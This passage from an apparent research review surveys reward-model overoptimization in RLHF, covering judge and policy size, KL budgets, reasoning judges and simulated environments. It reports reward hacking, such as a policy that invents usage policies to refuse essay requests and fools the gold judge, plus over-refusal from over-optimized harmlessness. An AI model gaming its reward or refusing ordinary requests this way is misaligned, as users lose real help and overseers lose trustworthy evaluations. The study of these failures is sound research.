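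| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | Onset, 0.5B policy | Onset, 1.5B policy | Depth, 0.5B policy | Depth, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 17 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.76 | 13 | – | 0.99 | – |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 34 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.83 | 17 | – | 0.85 | – |
| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 23 | – | 0.67 | – |
| Qwen 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 23 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 45 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

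Policies tended to exploit better judges less deeply. Over all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between final depth and judge AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, policies exploited the larger judge less deeply. Across families, size predicted depth poorly, since the depth for judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

Wang planned two comparisons of onset in which the gap between judge and policy and the quality of the judge lead to opposite predictions. The first compares the 0.5-billion-parameter policy paired with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge to the 1.5-billion-parameter policy paired with the 7-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter judge is weaker but has a larger lead over its policy, both in parameters and in skill. (Wang measures the lead in skill as the log odds of the judge's AUC minus the log odds of the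 policy's accuracy.) If the gap determined onset, the pairing with the larger lead should have reached a given fooled fraction no sooner than the other. Instead, it reached 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner and 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner.

This comparison also holds when measured by KL divergence. The fooled fraction reached 0.3 at 5.0 to 7.3 nats with the weaker judge and at 13.5 to 15.8 nats with the stronger one, although only two of the four runs with the stronger judge recorded KL this way. In the second planned comparison, which used weaker judges for both policies, the fooled fraction again rose sooner in the pairing with the larger lead, by a factor of 1.6 at the lower threshold.

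Both comparisons count against the view that the gap determines when overoptimization begins, but they don't show that judge quality does. Onset had a rank correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero. There were only two policies, and for each one the gap equals the judge's log odds minus a constant, so the two explanations overlap heavily. Wang concludes that 12 pairings cannot formally separate them.

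Most of Wang's judges were also larger than the policy, but the gap matters most for oversight when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy against one smaller judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, and saw no sign that the policy exploited it faster than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. But the smaller judge was almost as capable as the policy, solving 58.5% of the test problems to the policy's 61%. The case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy clearly outperforms its judge, has not been tested in a design that separates the two explanations.

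Both explanations may be too general. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that the time to onset depended on how often the starting policy already produced a particular flaw, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. A more capable policy could start with more or fewer of the flaws that the judge accepts.

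### Larger policies against the same judge

With separate reward models, Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* provides the clearest evidence against extending this finding to judges. The researchers trained policies of four sizes against two judges with 4 billion parameters each, one that answered directly and one that reasoned first. The table shows when the gold rating peaked with the reasoning judge, and how much higher the peak was with the judge that answered directly.

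| Policy size | Peak with the reasoning judge | Advantage of the answer-only judge at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | near the end of training | −35 Elo points |
| 1.7 billion | near the end of training | +113 |
| 4 billion | about step 320 | +135 |
| 8 billion | about step 130 | +302 |

With the reasoning judge, larger policies peaked in quality sooner and lost more compared with the answer-only judge. The decline looks like ordinary overoptimization. In one comparison, the 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460 while its rating by the training judge kept rising.

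This early decline did not appear with the answer-only judge. Larger policies reached higher ratings, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450. This helps rule out the explanation that the shared learning rate was too high for the largest policy. Mahadik and colleagues' results make that explanation plausible, but too high a learning rate should have caused an early decline with both judges.

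The result may still not hold up. Each curve comes from a single run, and without reliable KL values it is unclear how far each policy had moved from its starting point when it peaked. The gold judge learned from votes on human-written stories, and the researchers did not establish that it could rate the policies' stories reliably. It also belongs to the same model family as the training judges and gives its verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with them, especially with the answer-only judges.

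Some evidence suggests that high gold ratings did not always mean good stories. In one setting with the answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line. A different, larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from policies trained with answer-only judges 42 times, which is no clear preference. The lack of decline in gold ratings could mean that the answer-only judge was harder to exploit, or that the policy was exploiting weaknesses the gold judge shared.

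In Wang's results, whether a larger policy reaches onset later or sooner depends on the judge and the threshold. At a fooled fraction of 0.3, the larger policy reached onset later with three of four judges, most clearly with Llama 3B. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the two policies reached 0.3 at about the same time, but the larger one reached 0.5 in about half as many steps. Wang gives little weight to the difference at 0.5 because final depth with that judge was only about 0.4. Some runs never reached 0.5, and small fluctuations determined when the others did.

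*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers the largest policies (7B, 14B and 32B parameters), all trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. The panel's reward peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B and step 400 for the 32B. Step 400 was the 32B run's last checkpoint, so its true peak may have come later. If policy size affected the peak here, the effect was the opposite of that in the creative-writing experiments.

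By the end of training, the panel's reward had fallen by less than 2% at every policy size, and there was only one run per policy. With curves that flat, a little noise could move the measured peak by many steps. The rise in wrongly credited criteria is stronger evidence, and it shows no effect of policy size.

These experiments differ in task, training algorithm, type of judge and definition of onset, so they don't directly contradict one another. They show that larger policies don't always exploit a fixed judge sooner, and that a developer can't count on the peak staying in place. The two judges used for creative writing were the same size and had learned from the same labels, but only the one that was more accurate on a test set led to the early decline.

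### Accurate judges that train worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges at every size. But policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings, and their peaks averaged 126 Elo points higher across all eight. They also lost less between the peak and the end of training, an average of 60 points compared with 130.

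More training could likewise make a judge more accurate but less useful as a reward. The researchers saved several versions of one reasoning judge during its training and used each to train a policy. A version with 79.2% accuracy led to a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

The accuracy figures come from stories written by people, and Razin and colleagues had found that such accuracy may not carry over to a policy's own answers. Two judges with the same error rate can also teach a policy different behaviour if one makes its mistakes at random and the other always favours the same trick. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning itself does harm. The answer-only judges imitated the gold judge's verdicts, while reinforcement learning rewarded the reasoning judges for reaching the right verdict, whatever their reasoning.

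With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that gold scores did not fall, and began to climb steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The answers revealed that the scores rose because the policy had learned to fool the gold judge. A policy based on Llama 3.1 would refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add a note saying that the refusal was correct. Asked for an essay about personal habits, it replied that the platform did not allow it to write essays. The gold judge gave this answer top marks, and rewriting the judge's instructions to target the trick did not help.

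The gold curve in this experiment has no peak, even though the policy's answers became useless. The trick also worked on a judge that had no role in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5. Researchers who looked only at gold scores and a popular benchmark would have concluded that reasoning judges solve overoptimization.

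How the reasoning judges were trained helps reconcile the two sets of results. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped this step and used only reinforcement learning, as in the creative-writing experiments, gold scores rose and fell much as they did with judges that don't reason. The imitation may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses to the small judge, so that a trick that worked on the small judge also worked on the gold judge.

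Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict whether gold scores would keep rising during policy training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, and gold scores kept rising when it supplied the reward. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 89.7 when given a rubric from the gold judge, but gold scores collapsed. Leaving out the imitation stage for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge lowered agreement by less than one point, but the decline in gold scores returned.

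Size still mattered among reasoning judges. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, gold scores peaked and then declined, though the peak was higher and the decline milder than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. Gold scores also rose when an 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned for longer, from about 43 tokens to about 200 and then about 980. These higher scores can't be taken as evidence of better quality, because the best-scoring policy was the one that refused to write essays.

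Zhou's experiments suggest that the order of the judge's work matters more than its length. A judge told to solve the problem again while looking at the proposed solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers from self-play. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. With this procedure as the reward, the share of wrong answers accepted stayed at zero throughout training. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem itself and a final answer to compare, which a short story or a piece of medical advice does not have.

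## Human ratings and production training runs

The available human ratings and independent benchmark results support the direction of the main trend from synthetic experiments, in which policies trained against better proxies improve further before quality declines. They show only roughly where quality peaks, because people have rated only a few levels of optimization in each experiment and developers of production systems rarely keep training a model that is getting worse.

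### Ratings of summaries

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, giving each policy a different KL penalty. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. Light optimization improved the policies' summaries. With stronger optimization, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predictions went with lower actual preference.

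The penalty controls the KL divergence only loosely. Three of the project's policies, all trained against this early reward model, ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from their starting point with penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. Halving the penalty multiplied the divergence by five. For the ideal policy with Gaussian scores, the divergence is proportional to 1/λ², so halving λ would multiply it by four. A developer who tunes the penalty without checking the divergence can easily overshoot the intended divergence.

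The project's final policy with 1.3 billion parameters ended at 18 nats, and the one with 6.7 billion ended at 14. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and the larger policy's about 65% of the time even after a correction for length. The policy at 250 nats produced the garbled summaries about gymnastics and broken fridges. These few points are compatible with OpenAI's rough figure of 10 nats for the peak, but they would also fit a peak at 5 or 20 nats. If quality peaks at 10 nats and the reinforcement learning law from 2022 holds, a policy keeps 95% of the maximum gain at 18 nats and loses all of it by 74 nats.

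Human ratings can't easily narrow that range, because quality changes so little near the peak. Suppose the best policy beats the starting policy in 70% of comparisons, and that win rates follow the same law. A policy at twice the peak budget would win about 68.5%. Separating the policies by two standard errors would take about 7,000 judgements of each policy, roughly a tenth of all the comparisons in the summarization project.

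### A weak proxy against a better one

Stiennon and colleagues also asked labellers to judge summaries selected by best-of-n from up to 2,048 candidates per post, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.6 nats. They made the selections with three reward models and with ROUGE, an older automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked at a smaller n with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

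This is direct evidence from human ratings that a better proxy can make the peak both later and higher. It is weaker evidence about size, because ROUGE is a different kind of measure from a reward model. The paper's conclusion compares ROUGE with the reward models, not the larger reward model with the smaller ones.

The project also measured how well each proxy predicted labellers' choices between two summaries, before and after optimization. The table gives the share of pairs in which each proxy agreed with a labeller. Both summaries in a pair came from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model.

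| | Summaries from the supervised model | Summaries from the optimized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 70% | 62% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 68% | 57% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |

After optimization, ROUGE did no better than chance. The larger reward model still did clearly better, even though the policy had been exploiting any errors it had. Its lead over the smaller model grew from about 2 points to 5, but the later figures have standard errors of about 2 points, so the growth could be noise.

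Agreement among the labellers fell by about as much as the reward models' accuracy did. The optimized policy's summaries were probably closer in quality and so harder to choose between. A drop in accuracy on a policy's own answers therefore does not prove that the policy is exploiting the proxy.

### Size, data and the number of draws in WebGPT

In early work with human comparisons, results differed on whether a larger reward model or more data improves accuracy more. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model's size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the data added about 1.1. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found that for answers to questions, doubling the size added about 0.4 points and doubling the data added about 1.8. They had only about 16,000 training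 comparisons and used models of up to 175 billion parameters, so a shortage of data may have limited accuracy more than model size did. Accuracy on a fixed test set also poorly predicts how well a reward model holds up when a policy is optimized against it.

Nakano and colleagues also worked out how many answers to sample when the computation per question is fixed, since the same amount can produce a few answers from a large model or many from a small one. They picked three efficient combinations of model size and number of answers, always with a reward model the same size as the policy.

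| Size of policy and reward model | Answers drawn | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 0.6 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 1.8 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 3.2 |

The number of answers worth drawing grew with model size, but these figures don't show where quality peaks. Drawing more answers becomes inefficient once the same computation would achieve more in a larger model, which can happen long before quality starts to fall. The policy and reward model grew together, so the trend can't be attributed to either one.

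The scores behind these choices came from another reward model with 175 billion parameters, trained on separate comparisons. Its predictions matched human preferences well for best-of-n with up to 64 answers. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. There was little sign at this level of selection (3.2 nats) that the chosen answers scored well because of the reward model's errors.

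Reinforcement learning did less well. People preferred its answers to the starting policy's 58% of the time, and adding it to best-of-64 helped little. Nakano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. One is that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from the starting policy and from best-of-n, which may have made it more robust to overoptimization by best-of-n than by reinforcement learning.

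### A held-out preference model

New human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a cheaper check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a preference model (their term for a reward model) on each half. They optimized policies against one preference model and used the other only to score the results. If the first model has learned a quirk from its half of the data, exploiting that quirk should raise a policy's score less under the second.

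The two scores agreed closely early in training, but the held-out model's score later fell below the other. In the main example, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. The gap marks an onset of overoptimization but doesn't show where the peak is.

The check also misses any error that the two preference models share, as Bai and colleagues point out. Both models were trained on answers from the same kinds of model, rated by the same pool of workers. A hand-written test about how US presidential elections work shows what a shared error might look like. One answer admitted not knowing. The other was fluent but wrong, claiming among other things that there are 270 electors in all (there are 538), and the preference models scored it much higher. A policy that learned to give fluent, wrong answers instead of admitting ignorance could raise both models' scores.

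Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in two sets of experiments. In the first, they trained each policy against a preference model of the same size. In the second, they trained all seven against a single 52-billion-parameter preference model.

Comparing the two sets at the same policy size isolates the effect of the preference model. Policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly on a held-out 52-billion-parameter preference model, and Bai and colleagues conclude that larger preference models are more robust. Their conclusion agrees with the synthetic size trend and is based on human comparisons over a much wider range of sizes.

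The comparison probably overstates the difference, though. The 52-billion-parameter training and test models may have shared more errors with each other than with a small model. The smaller policies were also unstable, and the researchers had to cut some runs short. Almost all the preference comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so a small policy's answers were unfamiliar to every preference model.

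The second set also provides evidence about policy size. For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence, which matches the alpha term in the 2022 laws. Larger policies started with higher reward, but the lines for different policy sizes were roughly parallel, so they gained about as much reward for the same KL divergence. These rewards are preference model scores and don't show whether people would have seen the same gains.

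### What the crowdworkers saw

Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare versions of the 52-billion-parameter policy from different points in training. The policy improved substantially, but the ratings did not match the preference model's predictions. They attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the policy's answers having moved away from those used to train the preference model.

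Fresh comparisons helped, as they did in the synthetic experiments of Wolf and colleagues. Bai and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in their preference data. The first used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The second used the same number, split evenly between answers from early models, best-of-n sampling and policies from previous rounds of reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

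A single peak budget may also be too simple for a general assistant. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending professional help whenever users expressed the slightest distress. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness while under-optimizing for helpfulness. The policy's scores were already near the top of the preference data's range on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but still well within that range on ordinary requests.

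The preference data made the preference model easy to exploit on dangerous requests. Workers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the model learned what to avoid but was trained on few examples of a thoughtful reply to such requests. A flat refusal was enough for a high score. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests. A KL divergence averaged over all prompts would hide that the policy was over-optimized on some and under-optimized on others.

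### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025) provides a more recent test with larger reward models. The developers trained reward models of four sizes with the same recipe on 82,000 preference pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 93.2% with 14 billion, 93.6% with 32 billion and 95.2% with 72 billion, an average gain of just under one point per doubling.

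Far more preference data did not improve the largest model's final result. The developers also started from a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on about 15 million preference examples. It was ahead early in training, but the ordinary 72-billion-parameter model caught up and finished slightly higher.

The difference between the reward models was clearer once a policy had trained against them. The policy trained with the smallest reward model had learned to write longer answers, and it lost much more of its ArenaHard score than the others did under style control, which corrects for presentation. The developers observed that smaller reward models tended to score answers more on style than on overall quality.

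GPT-4 Turbo judges ArenaHard, so the benchmark is independent of the reward models but not of language models in general. The policy that Liu and colleagues had trained to refuse essay requests scored highly on another version of the benchmark. Style control removes one known way of earning undeserved credit, but not any that remain unidentified.

The largest reward model's advantage in mathematics is harder to dismiss because the answers can be checked, but it is only indirect evidence about preferences. The developers had removed mathematics prompts from this stage of training because reward models judge them unreliably. In early experiments, keeping the prompts lowered accuracy on one competition by 2%.

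Even the 72-billion-parameter reward model led to a sharp decline on one independent test. The developers used it to train their 8-billion-parameter model, which can answer with or without reasoning first. That model's ArenaHard score rose from 70.0 to 90.1, and its mathematics and coding scores also rose. But its score on IFEval, which automatically checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from 70.8 to 50.1.

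The developers explain that the qualities people prefer in an answer can conflict with strict obedience to such constraints. On that account, the reward model was a good proxy for general preference but a bad one for following instructions exactly. A further stage of training with automatic checks raised the IFEval score to 90.4 and lowered the ArenaHard score by about 2 points. The published before-and-after scores don't show whether IFEval rose before it fell, so the two goals may have conflicted from the start.

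### When the developers stopped

The main NVIDIA runs against the 72-billion-parameter reward model lasted about 800 steps and had no KL penalty. In tests of different training settings, the developers chose the best version saved before training collapsed. The table gives the step and scores of those versions. "Equal weighting" means that each answer counts equally in the update, so long answers don't dominate it. "Bounded rewards" means that the developers rescaled the scores for each prompt and squeezed them between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of extreme scores.

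| Reward model | Settings | Step | ArenaHard | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| 7 billion | KL penalty, equal weighting | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| 7 billion | KL penalty, equal weighting, bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| 72 billion | KL penalty, equal weighting, bounded rewards | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| 72 billion | None of these | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

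The 72-billion-parameter rows come from a different, much stronger policy, so the reward model did not cause the difference in level. Within those rows, the safeguards did not help noticeably, and the developers recommend using them only when a run becomes unstable.

With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, bounding the rewards allowed 400 more steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points. The score with style control fell by 0.8 points, and accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 53.2% to 51.2%. These drops could be the start of a decline that the ordinary score did not show, but they are small, as is the gain, and the two versions came from runs with different settings.

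Training may also collapse well after quality has peaked, or while the policy could still have improved against the same reward model. With the reward model fixed at 7 billion parameters, changes to the optimizer alone moved the last useful checkpoint from step 350 to step 950.

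## Optimizer strength beyond parameter count

Without gaining parameters, an optimizer can become stronger by searching differently, training longer, controlling its actions more finely or reasoning before it answers. Comparing these changes requires a common measure of optimization, and KL divergence works as one only within a single method.

### What a nat buys

When Gao and colleagues optimized the same policy with best-of-n and with PPO, PPO used far more KL divergence for a similar effect. With PPO, gold reward rose more slowly per nat and also fell more slowly after the peak.

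Best-of-n only selects among answers that the starting policy writes, and drawing ten times as many adds only 2.3 nats of KL divergence. PPO changes the policy at every step, and each change builds on the last. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This would happen if successive updates pushed in much the same direction, because the distance from the start would be proportional to the number of steps and KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Doubling the length of a run then quadruples the divergence, and a proxy that doubles the KL divergence at the peak allows only about 41% more steps.

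The rule didn't hold in Wang's experiments with language-model judges. A larger judge delayed exploitation by a bigger factor when the delay was measured in training steps than when it was measured in divergence, which is the reverse of what the rule predicts. This may be because policies diverged more slowly when trained against the larger judge.

Gao and colleagues point out that a policy trained with reinforcement learning can drift in ways that raise neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Suppose that every answer involves 20 independent choices between two equally good wordings, and that the starting policy picks each wording half the time. A policy that always picks the first wording has diverged from the starting policy by 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats, but its answers are no better or worse. Best-of-n would need almost three million draws to diverge as much. Conversely, a small, well-aimed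 change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats.

Sampling methods use little more KL divergence than their reward gains require. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of answers comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between expected proxy reward and KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues also found the same data law for best-of-n as for exponential tilting, an idealized form of reinforcement learning. PPO's extra divergence therefore seems to come from how it trains the policy, not from the goal of maximizing reward within a KL limit.

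This is why the KL at which quality peaks under one method can't be used as the budget for another. Proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to √KL under both best-of-n and PPO. Suppose, for illustration, that PPO's score rose a third as fast, so that PPO needed nine times as many nats to reach the same score. If quality peaked at the same proxy score under both methods, the peak might come at 6 nats for best-of-n and 54 for PPO. A developer who stopped PPO at 6 nats would then get only about 70% of the available gain, according to the reinforcement learning law. A budget of 54 nats would not limit best-of-n in practice, because reaching it would take nearly 10²⁴ samples per prompt.

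PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy score. PPO at first needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but then peaks at a higher gold score. Proxy score is therefore the better measure for comparing methods that use the same proxy. It doesn't work across proxies with different scales, and it stops being informative once a judge's score reaches its maximum.

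### Whether a KL penalty does more than stop training early

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping early. The stronger penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading.

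They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and other work conflicts with it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may take more steps to reach that divergence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 policies with several kinds of restraint and used early stopping in every run. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preference comparisons for the proxy and judged the final answers. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won against reference answers.

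| | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

If a KL penalty were only a form of early stopping, the runs without one should have done about as well as the penalized runs. The comparison somewhat favors the penalized runs, though, because the researchers tuned the penalty's strength and so had more chances to find a good result. The two studies also used different training algorithms. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy and so slows the policy's drift from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues used a simplified form of GRPO that makes one update per batch and has no such limit, so an explicit penalty may have made more difference.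 Gao and colleagues could not explain why PPO's built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

A second experiment shows more directly that divergence does not determine quality. In a reference reset, the developer periodically replaces the policy from which the penalty measures divergence with the current policy. In theory, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the proxy score and λ is the strength of the penalty, so i rounds multiply it by exp(ir/λ), the same as one round with a penalty of λ/i. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues found that no strength of the ordinary penalty matched resets on gold score for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The gold model scored summaries from the reset run above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary penalty. Resets also helped two other models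 but made almost no difference to the strongest one.

They attribute the gain to the policy's tendency, after long training between resets, to settle where small changes to its parameters hardly affected the reward. The proxy was more accurate there. If a tiny change to an answer makes the proxy score jump, the jump is probably an error, because real quality rarely changes so sharply. Gradient regularization penalizes steep changes in reward to steer the policy directly toward regions where the reward is stable, but it could still lead to a broad region where the proxy is wrong.

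*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) restricts the policy to answers like those in the proxy's training data. Gold reward kept rising at divergences where runs with an ordinary KL penalty had already begun to overoptimize. Two policies equally far from the starting point can differ in whether their answers are ones the proxy can score reliably. The divergence at which gold reward peaks therefore depends on the proxy, the training algorithm and its settings.

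### Capability in simulated environments

Researchers can vary an optimizer's capability more freely in simulations, where they write both the proxy and the true reward as formulas. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to maximize nine flawed, hand-written proxies across four environments: highway traffic, COVID response, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing. True reward fell with five of the proxies, and with four of those it fell abruptly once the policy network passed a certain size.

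Network size was the main variable and ranged over two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. Pan and colleagues checked three other forms of capability in one environment each:

- Longer training in Riverraid raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. The proxy under-penalized jerky movement. This rise and fall is the closest match to the language-model curves, although the paper does not count this proxy among the five harmful ones.
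- Finer control of acceleration in traffic left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
- More COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, also left the proxy reward about the same and slightly lowered the true reward.

In one traffic environment, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, and the policy controls some of the cars. The true reward favours short average commutes and gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Policies with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies above a certain network size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

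Average speed can improve while the average commute gets worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 cars each have a kilometre to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 drive at 18 metres per second and each trip takes 56 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 20 metres per second and finish in 50 seconds, and average speed rises to 19 metres per second even with the stopped car counted as zero. But if the simulation runs for ten minutes, the stopped car's commute counts as 600 seconds, which raises the average commute to 77.5 seconds. The stopped car can lower average speed by at most a twentieth, but it keeps raising the average commute for as long as it waits.

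This example was the only case across the environments tested in which proxy and true reward were negatively correlated. Reward hacking also occurred where the correlation was clearly positive. More capable policies did not always earn less true reward. In Riverraid, a proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned more points, so the true reward rose too.

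Some of the failures depend on the choice of true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but made treatment more expensive by using more insulin, a trade-off many patients would not regard as a failure.

Distance from a trusted policy was an unreliable warning sign here, just as KL divergence is for language models. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a policy people had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector based on average distance scored 88.9% in a traffic bottleneck, but only 52.7% in the merging example and 45.2% in the COVID environment.

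### Abrupt breaks and smooth curves

The smoothness of Gao and colleagues' curves doesn't rule out breaks like those in the simulations. Each of their curves follows one policy as it moves away from its starting point, whereas Pan and colleagues trained a separate policy for each network size and compared the final results. Gao and colleagues also tried only two policy sizes, which is too few to reveal a threshold.

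Averaging may also hide sudden changes. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic, as the riddle about the sponge and the pothole showed. If the policy starts giving bad answers that the proxy scores highly at a different point for each prompt, the average over many prompts declines gradually. A traffic policy faces nearly the same situation repeatedly, so one change of strategy shifts its overall score abruptly. If this explanation is right, language models should also show abrupt changes when a single way of exploiting the proxy works on every prompt.

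Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. But the simulations suggest that a strategy as simple as stopping a car on a ramp can cause a break. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that behaviour can shift suddenly even when the mechanisms behind it develop gradually, and that scaling laws fitted to small models offer limited insight into larger ones.

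Greater capability can also reduce reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a specification and some visible tests, then checks their programs with hidden tests. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. A correct program also passes all the visible tests, so an agent that can write one doesn't need a shortcut. In the merging environment, by contrast, the harmful strategy earned more proxy reward than the honest one, and a better optimizer was more likely to find it.

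In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models played simple grid-based games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two. This pattern held in models of up to 14 billion parameters, with neither an improvement nor a sudden break.

### Reasoning before the answer

A policy can also spend more computation on each answer by reasoning first. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested whether reasoning makes the policy exploit a reward sooner. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the same reward model, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. To create a known flaw, they added half a standard deviation to the reward whenever the response contained the word "absolutely". The table gives the share of responses that contained the word.

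| Training step | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning policy exploited the flaw sooner, even though it initially used the word less often. By step 100 the two policies used it almost equally often, so the lack of reasoning only delayed the exploitation. Both policies went from occasional to near-constant use within about 30 steps, an abrupt change that one would expect from a trick that works on every prompt.

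The test measures how quickly a policy finds the planted bonus, not when quality peaks, and adding an extra "absolutely" to earn the bonus does little harm to quality. The test also measures speed in training steps, and the reasoning policy may have moved further from its starting point per step. The bonus is unusually easy to exploit, because one word earns it whatever the question.

Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for flaws that nobody had planted, by comparing responses before and after ordinary training. Both policies' responses grew by about 170 words. The policy without reasoning added 6.8 bullet points per response, compared with 3.1 for the reasoning policy. The share of responses that praised their own answer rose by 22 percentage points with reasoning and 11 without, and the share that ended by inviting the user to continue rose by 23 points with reasoning and 18 without. Reasoning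 seems to have changed which habits training encouraged as well as how soon they appeared. Although it sped up exploitation, it also improved scores on chat benchmarks.

### Predicting onset before training

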